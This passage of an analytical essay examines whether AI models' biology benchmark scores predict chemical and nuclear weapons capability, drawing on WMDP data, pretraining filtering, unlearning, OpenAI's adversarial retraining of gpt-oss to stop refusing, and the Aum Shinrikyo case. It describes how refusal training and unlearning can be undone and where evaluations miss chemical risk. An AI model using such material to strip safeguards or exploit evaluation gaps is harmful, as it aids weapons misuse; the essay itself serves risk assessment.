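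An exam also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another, whereas someone making a weapon has to get through every stage. If a model diagnoses failed reactions expertly but proposes unworkable routes, its troubleshooting is of little use to a novice. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that the novice might get a workable route from a specialised tool or another person, which would make the troubleshooting more useful. But the model's effect would then depend on what else the novice has, which a biology score doesn't measure.

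OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them. To test how dangerous the larger one could become in hostile hands, OpenAI rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests and trained it further on expert data relevant to biological risk. OpenAI then ran five tests, on biological threats, virology and laboratory protocols. The retrained model did not reach OpenAI's High capability threshold, and OpenAI recorded this result for biological and chemical risk together. An attacker interested in chemical weapons would presumably retrain the model on chemistry instead. If laboratory skills were fully general, the biological training should have brought out most of the model's chemical capability too, but the five tests contained no chemistry that could show whether it had.

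## Whether biology and chemistry scores rise together

If models that score well in biology reliably scored well in chemistry too, a developer could use biology results as evidence about chemistry without a theory of shared skills. Researchers can check this by giving many models the same tests and calculating the correlation, r, between their biology and chemistry scores. It is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when a straight line does not help predict one score from the other. Few organisations publish both scores for the same models, but there is plenty of evidence on whether scores in different subjects rise together.

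### One general ability, or many

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It sorted the benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 within a group and 0.68 across groups, a surprisingly small drop. None of the groups is biology or chemistry, though, so the result applies to those subjects only by analogy.

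Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. That sum captured about half of the variation and gave the most weight to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, studied 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and found that all 28 correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. Psychologists see the same pattern in human test scores, and it led Charles Spearman to propose a general factor of intelligence.

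The other half of the variation means a model could be excellent in biology and ordinary in chemistry. Epoch's analysis found one smaller pattern in that half, which the author calls "Claudiness". Several Claude models were strong at tasks that require acting on a computer and weaker at advanced maths and vision.

Epoch's author offers two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. The author leans slightly towards the contingent world but calls the evidence weak. If the world is deep, biology should remain a proxy for chemistry through almost any change in training, but if it is contingent, the link lasts only as long as developers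 keep investing in both.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that about half of AI safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability, and that measures of weaponisation risk had significant negative correlations with it. The correlations are negative because a safety score falls as a model's hazardous knowledge rises, so more capable models looked less safe. This fits the idea that dangerous knowledge in every field rises with general ability. But biology and chemistry scores could each track general ability fairly well and track each other less closely. In a hypothetical case where each correlates at 0.7 with general ability and they share nothing else, their correlation with each other is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

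### The same models in both fields

The best direct evidence is in Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covers 18 models. Three were tested both with and without extended reasoning, giving 21 sets of scores. Each model was tested on the 1,273 biology and 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice set that Google and Meta used. For comparison, two experts in each field, working without outside resources, averaged 60.5% in biology and 43.3% in chemistry.

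The last column of the table shows how far each model's chemistry score is, in percentage points, from the score predicted by its biology score. The predictions come from a straight line fitted to all 21 pairs of scores.

| Model | Biology (%) | Chemistry (%) | Chemistry against the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.7 | 71.8 | −3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 87.1 | 75.3 | +1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3 | 72.3 | −0.8 |
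| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.3 | 78.9 | +5.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 69.9 | −1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2 | 79.4 | +8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85.1 | 69.4 | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.4 | 77.2 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 83.4 | 67.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.2 | 65.7 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.0 | 64.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9 | 60.3 | −7.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.2 | 69.6 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.6 | 64.5 | −1.2 |
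| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.3 | 64.5 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.7 | 59.8 | −4.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 79.4 | 65.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 78.6 | 61.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.0 | 54.7 | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5 | 53.7 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.6 | 53.2 | +3.2 |

The 21 pairs of biology and chemistry scores have a correlation of 0.86, which supports using biology as a proxy for chemistry. The weakest models in biology are also the weakest in chemistry, and no model is near the top in one field and near the bottom in the other.

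Biology and chemistry scores match less closely at the top of the table. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B are within half a point of each other in biology, but their chemistry scores range from 69.4% to 79.4%. o4-mini ranks first in biology and sixth in chemistry.

Extended reasoning also raises chemistry scores much more than biology scores. It adds 6.9 points in chemistry and 0.5 in biology for Qwen3-32B, 7.1 and 1.6 for Qwen3-8B, and 3.0 and 0.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who switched reasoning on and re-ran only the biology test would see almost no change. One likely cause is that the biology questions are too easy to show the improvement, since even the weakest model beats the experts on them by 11 points. The newest models in the table date from spring 2025, and later flagships presumably have even less room to improve on the biology set.

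### Troubleshooting tests as predictors

WMDP tests knowledge, whereas OpenAI's biology verdicts depend heavily on troubleshooting. Shanghai AI Lab gave the same models two troubleshooting tests: the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA, and BioLP-Bench, in which a model has to find the critical mistake in a biological procedure. It also gave them the toxicity and safety questions from ChemBench, a general chemistry benchmark. The table shows the correlations calculated from the published scores.

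| Biology test | With WMDP biology | With WMDP chemistry | With ChemBench toxicity and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | – | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both troubleshooting tests predict chemistry knowledge about as well as they predict biology knowledge. The type of test seems to matter more than the subject, which supports the view that a biology test partly measures something general. But BioLP-Bench, where the model has to find the mistake without a list of options, is a poor predictor of all three knowledge tests. Claude Sonnet 4 comes second on it with 44.6%, against 38.4% for human experts, and is in the lower half of the table for chemistry. (Refusals could explain part of this if the model declined some chemistry questions and lost the marks.)

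Even when the type of task is the same, biology and chemistry scores don't necessarily rise together. Shanghai AI Lab also asked the models to predict whether proteins are toxic and, separately, whether small molecules are. The two sets of scores correlate at only 0.48. o4-mini scored highest on proteins, at 91.0%, but below average on molecules, at 54.5%. Most models scored between 50% and 63% on molecules, so there was little variation to predict, but the result is still some evidence against the idea that the same reasoning works equally well in both fields.

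A verdict on chemical capability depends most on whether models that troubleshoot well in biology also troubleshoot or plan routes well in chemistry. None of these chemistry tests covers troubleshooting or route planning. Their results show that models which know more biology generally know more chemistry, but that isn't enough to support OpenAI's inference.

### Refusal is a different measurement

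Some of the most widely quoted comparisons between the two fields count refusals, which reflect a model's safety training more than its capability. For example, with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's WMDP biology score rose by less than a point, while its refusal rate on one set of dangerous biology requests rose from 67.9% to 95.6%.

Refusal tests give conflicting results about which field models guard better, as the two that Shanghai AI Lab used show. On HarmfulQA, a set of openly dangerous questions, every model refused more often in biology than in chemistry, usually by a wide margin. GPT-4o refused 93.3% of the biology questions and 10.4% of the chemistry ones. On SoSBench, 18 of the 21 sets of results showed a higher refusal rate in chemistry. DeepSeek-V3 refused 12.8% of the biology requests and 47.6% of the chemistry ones.

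The content of the questions probably explains much of this. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) bases its chemistry requests on substances with the highest ratings for both flammability and instability in a fire-safety standard. The chemistry part is therefore mainly about explosives, while the biology part is about infectious disease. A model that is careful about explosives but careless about toxic chemicals could still score well on the chemistry part.

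Jiang and colleagues tested 26 models and used GPT-5 to judge how often their answers broke a safety policy. Seventeen models broke it less often in chemistry, and nine less often in biology. Grok 3 broke the policy in 89.4% of biology cases and 63.8% of chemistry cases, while Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning did so in 5.6% and 15.8%. A model can also have a low rate because it lacks the knowledge to answer dangerous questions. Jiang and colleagues think this explains only a few of the harmless responses and attribute the rest to safety training.

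### Why a high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks

A correlation describes a whole group of models, but a developer needs to judge one. Suppose, as an invented example, that biology and chemistry scores have a correlation of 0.9, slightly higher than in the WMDP data. Measure both in standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores spread around their average. The best prediction for a model's chemistry score is then r times its biology score, and if the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of models fall within

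± 1.96 × √(1 − r²) = ± 1.96 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ ± 0.85 standard deviations

of that prediction. For a model one standard deviation above average in biology, the prediction for chemistry is 0.9, and the band runs from 0.05 to 1.75. At the lower end the model is an average chemist, and at the upper end it is better than about 96% of the models in the group.

The prediction gets worse when the comparison includes only the best models, because they resemble each other in biology. Let u be the spread of biology scores among those models, as a fraction of the spread in the full group. If the line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation within the smaller group is

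r′ = r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

With r = 0.9 and u = 0.3, this gives 0.27 ÷ √0.2629, or about 0.53. Statisticians call this effect range restriction. The relationship between the fields has not changed, and the band is still ±0.85. But chemistry scores in this group already fall within about ±1.00 of their average, so the biology test narrows the uncertainty by only 15%.

The real scores closely match the formula's prediction. In the WMDP data, 11 sets of scores reach at least 83% in biology, and the spread of their biology scores is 0.37 times that of the full set. The formula predicts that the correlation will drop from 0.86 to about 0.54, and for these 11 it is 0.57. With so few models, the standard 95% interval for that figure runs from just below zero to 0.87. This interval is too narrow, because it treats the models as independent and several are versions of each other.

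Epoch AI also warns that when a benchmark covers models released years apart, scores correlate highly whatever the subjects are, because newer models beat older ones on almost any test. Such a correlation can be accurate but of little use for judging a new flagship model, which a developer compares with its closest rivals.

A biology score can support a safety verdict on chemistry without predicting an exact chemistry score. If a model scores far above or below the biology threshold, even a wide range of predicted chemistry scores may fall entirely on the same side of the corresponding chemistry threshold. This is less useful for a model close to the threshold, and it depends on someone having worked out which chemistry score corresponds to the biology threshold.

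### Removing biology on purpose

All of these correlations come from models whose training data presumably included both sciences in the usual proportions. The commentator osint4cbrne argues in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that a proxy works only until the two things it covers diverge. Developers can deliberately make biology and chemistry scores diverge by keeping biology out of a model's training data.

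O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), on 550 billion tokens of text. They used a larger model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strong filter deleted every flagged document, removing 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In the final phase, a weaker filter used a trained classifier to keep flagged documents it judged harmless, and removed 4.96%.

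O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering on the biology part of WMDP. Someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the original questions, so they dropped those that other models could guess from the options alone. They also built a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the list of options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their ignorance also persisted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out.

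O'Brien and colleagues did not report chemistry separately. They checked for side effects with MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects. After excluding four biological subjects, they saw no drop in the remaining 53, only two of which are chemistry. If each subject counted equally and the model lost 20 points in both chemistry subjects, the average would fall by about 0.75 points, which would be easy to miss. The result suggests that general ability held up, but it is very weak evidence about chemistry. A filter built from biological terms probably removes little organic chemistry, though it may remove some text on toxins.

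If filtering biology out of the training data lowers a model's biology score but not its chemistry score, the model would look harmless in biology and normal in chemistry, and the trend line from the paired scores could not predict its chemistry score. For example, a model that guesses at random on four-option questions scores about 25%. For a biology score of 25%, the line fitted to the 21 pairs predicts a chemistry score of −23%, which is impossible.

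Biology and chemistry scores may still rise together after mild filtering of biology training data. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss and reused its CBRN filter from GPT-4o. To measure the effect, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had the full amount of biology data and similar scores on general tests. After both models were trained in the same way to stop refusing, gpt-oss was "not off trend" in biology. A model can apparently learn much the same biology from half as many examples, so a developer's statement that it reduced biology data is weak evidence of whether the biology score still fits the model's other scores.

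The effect of filtering may also depend on model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), as summarised in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtered the training data of small language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance in the target domain more in larger models. If that holds for models many times larger, filtering would open a wider gap between biology and chemistry in the models that matter most. That paper's own experiments use models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They measure how much computing it takes to restore the lost ability, and they include no chemistry comparison.

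Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, so that the developer can remove those parameters afterward. The developer then has two versions of one model, perhaps a full one for trusted scientists and a reduced one for everyone else. The public version's biology score would understate the full version's biology capability, while the two might be equally good at chemistry.

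### Unlearning after training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. This requires one set of documents to forget and another to retain. *The WMDP Benchmark* made this a standard experiment by supplying both test questions and the documents to forget.

Work since then has concentrated on biology and cybersecurity. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) applied a new unlearning method to two small models, Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, with ordinary encyclopaedia text as the material to retain. The method removed more hazardous knowledge than RMU, an established technique, and kept slightly more general ability. The paper measured forgetting with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions but not its chemistry questions. Running the chemistry questions before and after unlearning would directly test whether unlearning biology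 lowers chemistry scores, and would take little extra work.

Jiang and colleagues found that unlearning reduced harmful answers but might damage performance on tasks that need a lot of science. If unlearning lowers chemistry scores along with biology scores, biology remains a roughly valid proxy for chemistry. If it lowers only biology scores, the proxy is no longer valid, and the developer may not notice.

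Unlearned knowledge can also come back. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models treated by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on harmless encyclopaedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the biology knowledge they lacked. A low biology score after unlearning may therefore be temporary for an open-weight model.

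O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when given one. A filtered model with web search may therefore perform far better in biology than its score without search suggests, even without retraining. Circuit breaking blocked this use of supplied passages, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

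### Training a model on biology

Training a model to be better at biology might also improve its chemistry. The most ambitious experiment of this kind is OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, which Wallace and colleagues describe in more detail than the model card does. They assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, and let the model use a web browser during training.

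The training data makes the experiment hard to use for this purpose. Wallace and colleagues counted the WMDP chemistry questions as "biology-related" data, along with OpenAI's own multiple-choice questions on organic chemistry, covering naming compounds, reactions and molecules. The retrained model therefore had direct practice in chemistry, so nobody could say whether the biology training had caused any improvement in its chemistry. A WMDP chemistry score would be uninformative because the model had trained on the questions. All eight main evaluations, four from OpenAI and four from SecureBio, tested biology.

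Most of the gain in biology came from training the model to stop refusing and to use the browser better, and neither change is specific to biology. A model that no longer refuses dangerous requests will probably answer chemical ones too, and it can look up reactions as easily as viruses. Retraining a model for biological misuse would then also increase the help a user could get from it in chemistry, even if its knowledge of chemistry stayed the same.

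By contrast, training aimed at a specific biological skill achieved less. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to find errors that o3 had inserted into published protocols, because this was the skill on which gpt-oss trailed human experts most. It still fell short of them afterwards. If targeted practice does so little for the skill it targets, there is not much reason to expect it to greatly improve performance in a neighbouring science.

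## Chemical weapons: precursors, production and delivery

Even if a biology score perfectly predicted a chemistry score, both would measure what a model knows, and a chemical weapon takes more than knowledge. An attacker has to obtain the precursors, which are the chemicals used to make the agent. They then have to make enough of the agent without poisoning themselves and deliver it to the people they want to harm.

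The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 experts from academia and industry lists what has historically stopped people from making highly toxic agents illegally. The obstacles are the know-how in troubleshooting, optimisation and scaling up that comes with experience, and access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. Biological weapons evaluations of AI models measure part of this know-how but do not measure access.

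### What biology tests measure at each stage

Biology tests barely cover acquisition. None of the eight tests behind OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra deals with finding a supplier or passing its checks. Obtaining a pathogen involves obstacles such as culture collections that vet customers and companies that screen DNA orders. The chemical trade has different suppliers and laws, so a model might give good answers about those obstacles and still give poor ones about buying chemicals.

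The tests have most to offer on production, since they measure troubleshooting, though not the planning of a reaction route.

Biology questions about contamination are weak evidence of whether a model can help someone handle toxic chemicals safely. Virologists and chemists both work with things that could kill them, but a virologist is mainly trying to keep something alive and contained, while a chemist is trying not to breathe or touch a substance that can injure within minutes. Test scores also don't reflect how serious an error would be in practice. A wrong answer on a troubleshooting test loses one mark, but someone making a nerve agent in secret could die from following it. A model that is right nine times out of ten might therefore be much less useful to that person than its score suggests.

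Scaling up is a separate difficulty, because a reaction that works in a flask can fail or run out of control in a large vessel. Scaling up is also hard in biology, but there the difficulty is keeping large numbers of organisms healthy. The published biology tests mostly cover bench work, so they measure neither difficulty.

Delivery means exposing people to a harmful dose of the agent, which depends on how the substance behaves in air, the place and the weather. Some of this also applies to biological agents, so a biology test that covered it might be a fair proxy. But the tests that developers rely on cover laboratory work and not delivery.

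### Why quantity matters differently

The starting quantity matters much less for a contagious pathogen than for a chemical, because the pathogen multiplies after release. Suppose, as an invented example, that each infected person infects two others and nothing slows the spread. One initial case leads to 1,023 total cases after nine rounds of infection. If the attacker releases ten times as much and starts with ten cases, the outbreak is only about 3.3 rounds ahead, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is roughly 10. Ten times as much of a chemical might harm ten times as many people, but the harm would not keep multiplying.

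Some biological agents differ less from chemical weapons. Anthrax bacteria infect people but do not normally pass from one person to another, and toxins cannot multiply. An attacker using either has to make and spread enough to reach every victim, as with a chemical. But someone growing bacteria can start from a small sample, whereas a chemist needs precursors in proportion to the product.

### Controls on precursors, and their limits

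Producing a chemical weapon takes precursors in quantity, so governments can make it harder by monitoring the trade in them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals of concern in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, including the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some small-scale peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. Member countries declare their facilities and activities involving these chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations on site. Many governments also require a licence to export precursors, and the Australia Group, an informal association of countries, keeps a common list of what to control.

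A model can name a precursor in seconds, but the buyer still needs a licence or a convincing business, and a supplier willing to ship. Each contact leaves a record that someone might notice. If acquiring precursors is the bottleneck, better chemical advice doesn't help much, and neither a biology score nor a chemistry score is strong evidence about the risk.

The OPCW working group reports that roughly 90 countries submit declarations and that nearly a third of them use non-standard formats, some of them handwritten. Staff type the contents in by hand. The OPCW therefore lacks the structured data it needs to spot trends and inconsistencies, such as one country's declared exports not matching another's declared imports. The declarations also describe whole industries, so it is mostly up to suppliers and national authorities to notice a single suspicious customer.

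The working group also says that thousands of possible relatives of known agents may be similarly lethal but fall outside the current controls. It recommends that the OPCW use AI planning software to look for routes to known agents that avoid scheduled precursors, so that it can find these gaps before anyone exploits them. It also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers adjusted a commercial drug-discovery model to propose toxic molecules instead of safe ones. The model generated tens of thousands of candidates, some of them related to known chemical weapons. These were computer predictions, and nobody made the molecules. Still, the experiment shows that specialised chemistry software can provide capabilities that a chatbot's biology score would not reflect.

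The argument from scarcity fails for some toxic industrial chemicals. Industry produces chlorine in large amounts for treating water and making plastics, and the Convention's schedules don't list it. Armies used it as a weapon in the First World War, and OPCW investigators have attributed chlorine attacks in Syria to the government's air force. The Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, scheduled or not, but this doesn't make chlorine hard to buy. Chlorine is much less potent than a nerve agent, so the difficulty lies in quantity and delivery. A model's skill at synthesis adds little here because chlorine can be bought ready-made.

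### Aum Shinrikyo's two programmes

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to bring about the apocalypse, tried to make both chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s. Because one organisation paid for both programmes, the case is the closest historical equivalent to an experiment on whether capability with one type of weapon transfers to the other. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, Aum recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers.

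The chemical programme produced sarin, which the cult used to kill and injure people on several occasions. The best-known attack, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed 13 people. *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* describes a sophisticated clandestine plant with its own chemists and more than 100 tons of chemical ingredients.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes two serious attempts, one with botulinum toxin and one with anthrax. Aum made an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain the toxin, but it had no effect on mice, or on a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned. Members sprayed it near two US naval bases, an airport and the Japanese parliament, and nobody fell ill. The anthrax came from a vaccine strain, and spraying it caused no known human casualties. Bleek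 thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never obtained dangerous strains of either organism, but he lists several later stages at which it would probably have failed anyway.

For *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. They concluded that its biological programme was a failure and that its chemical programme was more capable than the subway attack suggested. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference when the study came out, saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a person with the right training in chemistry can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

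That makes the chemistry sound easier than it was. Fox News' *Study*, a news report on the same findings, attributes Aum's success with sarin mainly to persistence and quotes a passage on the time terrorists need for trial and error. Aum had time to start again after 1990, when police arrested three of its leaders for land fraud and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. Its chemists also needed tacit knowledge, but they seem to have been able to acquire it through repeated attempts, while its biologists repeated attempts that had little chance of working.

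Aum is a difficult case for a developer that tests biology and draws conclusions about chemistry. Anyone who had assessed the cult in 1993 by its biological work would have wrongly ruled it out as a serious chemical threat. A developer could make the same mistake with a model if chemical weapons are easier to develop than biological ones, because the model might be able to help only with chemical weapons. Danzig's study is evidence that they are easier, at least for a well-funded group with trained chemists.

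The comparison is complicated because Aum spent the same money on both programmes but staffed them with different people. The man in charge of biological weapons had studied veterinary medicine and then virology, and according to Bleek he lacked tacit knowledge of working with bacteria. His skills failed to carry over even from one branch of biology to another. That is a reason to doubt that virology scores carry over to chemistry, but it also means that Aum might have done better in biology with a microbiologist. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses that the cult failed despite impressive resources and high motivation, so a lack of effort does not explain the result, though a poor match between staff and task might.

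A language model learns from text in both biology and chemistry, and the scores that Shanghai AI Lab published suggest that models with more knowledge of biology usually know more chemistry too. A gap between the two as wide as Aum's is therefore less likely in a model than in a cult, unless the developer has deliberately removed one of the subjects.

Bleek also warns against generalising from one group, especially one this strange, and attributes the cult's failures as much to its own bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Like Breivik's bomb, the cult is a single case, so it cannot show how often success in one field goes with success in the other.

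The case is also weak evidence about how hard precursors are to get now. Aum bought its ingredients before the Convention came into force, and the cult's companies and plant would probably attract more attention today. The case does show that a supply of nerve agent does not guarantee mass casualties. CTC Sentinel points out that the cult killed relatively few people in a crowded, enclosed subway, and concludes that even terrorists with scientific knowledge and a great deal of money did not build true weapons of mass destruction. The attack injured more than 6,000 people, by the count in the Fox News report, so it was hardly a failure from the cult's point of view. But Aum was much better at making nerve agent than at using it, and no biology test measures the ability to deliver a chemical agent.

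### What the Vienna survey found

With so few historical cases, some researchers have asked experts instead. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, report a year-long study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. After a literature review and interviews, they sent specialists a survey of about 150 questions on how AI might affect each stage of making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons over the next five to ten years. Respondents answered some questions on a rating scale and others in writing. They saw the sections that matched their expertise and could skip any question. Workshop participants then discussed the results and tried to forecast future developments.

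Bajema and Zarka give no total number of respondents, only the range for most of the core questions on each weapon.

| Weapon | Experts per question | Where they expected AI to help | What they expected to remain difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 20–42 | Simulation and modelling, with modest gains in manufacturing and enrichment | Classified or missing data, tacit knowledge, complex and closely guarded production |
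| Biological | 29–53 | Early research and design, laboratory automation, larger-scale production | Unpredictable living systems, laboratory skill, testing designs in practice |
| Chemical | 17–34 | Predicting toxicity, designing molecules, improving processes, finding suppliers | Skilled chemists, suitable facilities, safe handling |

The experts broadly agreed that AI speeds up people who already have skills and resources and does much less for novices. For all three types of weapon, they saw the most immediate danger in disinformation and operational planning rather than in making the weapons. On chemical weapons, they strongly agreed that AI can help predict toxicity, and many noted that such tools already exist. Most thought the claim that AI could automate most stages of production was overstated. Bajema and Zarka call AI's effect on chemical weapons "incremental gains, not a revolution".

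Respondents were more sceptical about nuclear weapons. They saw 3D printing and robotics as useful for non-nuclear parts but doubted their value for the most sensitive components. On biological weapons, most agreed that AI could help modify pathogens if good data were available, but they doubted that anyone could target an ethnic group precisely, because genetic markers unique to one group are rare.

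The study found AI most useful for biological weapons in early research, such as designing proteins, and for chemical weapons in acquisition and in planning and improving the synthesis. If that is right, biology tests used as a proxy for chemical capability are worst at covering the stages where AI most helps someone make a chemical weapon. In biology, those AI helps most are state programmes and scientists without weapons experience, while in chemistry they are people with some chemical training and those trying to evade export controls.

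In their survey, Bajema and Zarka treat biological and chemical weapons together for part of their analysis because they see similar patterns in both, with AI helping most in research and least in turning the product into a weapon. They also complain that concern about AI and biology has drawn attention away from nuclear and chemical risks, partly because analysts look at what people could do and neglect what they want to do. The experts they interviewed think most terrorists prefer methods they know will work.

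These findings are opinion, and it is hard to judge how firm that opinion was because the published summary describes agreement in words such as "most" and "strong consensus" without giving percentages. Different people answered about each weapon, so some of the difference between the chemical and biological results may reflect differences between chemists and biologists. The questions covered specialised prediction software as well as chatbots, whereas developers' assessments are about general models. The experts also answered before the models of 2026 existed. The survey is useful for showing where specialists expect obstacles, but it does not measure how hard those obstacles are to overcome.

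### Remote and automated laboratories

The obstacles may change, and the strongest reason to expect this is that people can use some laboratories remotely. Customers send instructions to a cloud laboratory over the internet, and its robots and staff carry out the experiments. The OPCW working group cites a RAND count of 15 organisations that run one. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment based on the last result.

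The working group is concerned about the combination of planning software, remote laboratories and newer AI agents. Planning software can suggest a route to a molecule, which used to take an experienced chemist. A remote laboratory can then carry out the work, so in principle the customer never handles precursors or operates equipment. Newer AI agents can pursue a goal over long periods and try several approaches at once with little guidance. Authorities that watch for purchases of chemicals and equipment might get "only a partial picture", since the suspicious activity would consist of computer queries and job requests.

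If this happened, it would weaken several of the bottlenecks together, because the customer would need less tacit knowledge, no equipment and no protective clothing. The laboratory, rather than the customer, would have to buy the chemicals, and a legitimate business with a licence has a lot to lose from a dangerous order. The working group suggests that providers check who their customers are, screen requests and keep logs. A cloud laboratory that took these steps could catch someone who would otherwise have bought from many small suppliers.

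Remote laboratories help much less with large-scale production and delivery. They exist mainly for research, which needs small samples, not the quantities a weapon requires, and they do nothing to disperse an agent. The working group says that automated laboratories remain most common in advanced research settings, and it mentions a review that concluded the safety concerns are manageable if people act on them early. Bajema and Zarka's study found that automation in chemical synthesis lags behind biology because complicated reaction conditions and safety requirements keep people involved. For now, remote laboratories probably lower the barriers to biological work more than to chemical work.

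The working group's report also has a reputation for criticising the use of biology as a proxy. The commentator osint4cbrne calls it the first acknowledgement by a treaty body that treating the two fields together has a drawback. But the footnote to that passage attributes the criticism to independent commentary from November 2025, four months before the OPCW published the report. The criticism does not appear in the report's summaries, its 16 recommendations or its discussion of misuse. The closest the report comes is a suggestion that makers of chemical synthesis software could test for dangerous chemical abilities directly, adapting a proposal from work on biological design tools that developers should run such tests before releasing a tool.

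Automation might make biology tests better evidence about chemistry in one respect. Pipetting a virus and handling a reactive chemical are different physical skills, but sending instructions to a cloud laboratory, reading the results and correcting the next request are similar work in both fields. A model that ran biological experiments well in such a laboratory would probably run chemical ones better than one would predict from its answers to virology questions. Its usefulness to someone making a chemical weapon would depend mostly on whether the laboratory accepted the order and how that person planned to produce and deliver more than a sample.

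## Nuclear and radiological weapons: material, engineering and secrecy

Biology tests are poor evidence about both nuclear and radiological weapons capability, for different reasons, though OpenAI puts the two in a single Research Category. Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which only a large industrial plant can produce. A careless remote laboratory might one day make a chemical sample for a customer it had not checked, but nobody can order fissile material that way. Radiological weapons need no fissile material, because they would scatter radioactive substances already used in hospitals and factories.

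### Why the material comes first

Fissile material can sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split more nuclei. Nuclear weapons use either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that weapons need. The rest is chemically almost identical, so enrichment plants have to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass, repeating the process many times. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant has to extract it from the spent fuel, which is too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding.

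Both routes are industrial projects that strain even rich countries. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis notes that the wartime American enrichment complex took a year to produce enough uranium for a single bomb. Iraq later used one of the same methods, and Dennis thinks it could never have become a major producer that way. When Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it did not have enough material for even one bomb.

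Nobody can grow fissile material from a small sample or buy it ready-made, and good advice from a model doesn't change that. A plant that produces it is also hard to hide. US intelligence followed South Africa's covert bomb programme in reasonable detail, even though the programme was fairly small.

If someone stole fissile material or a friendly government supplied it, design and assembly would become the bottleneck, and a model's advice could matter much more. How much more depends on how hard it is to design a weapon without access to secrets, which an American laboratory tried to find out in the 1960s.

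### The Nth Country Experiment

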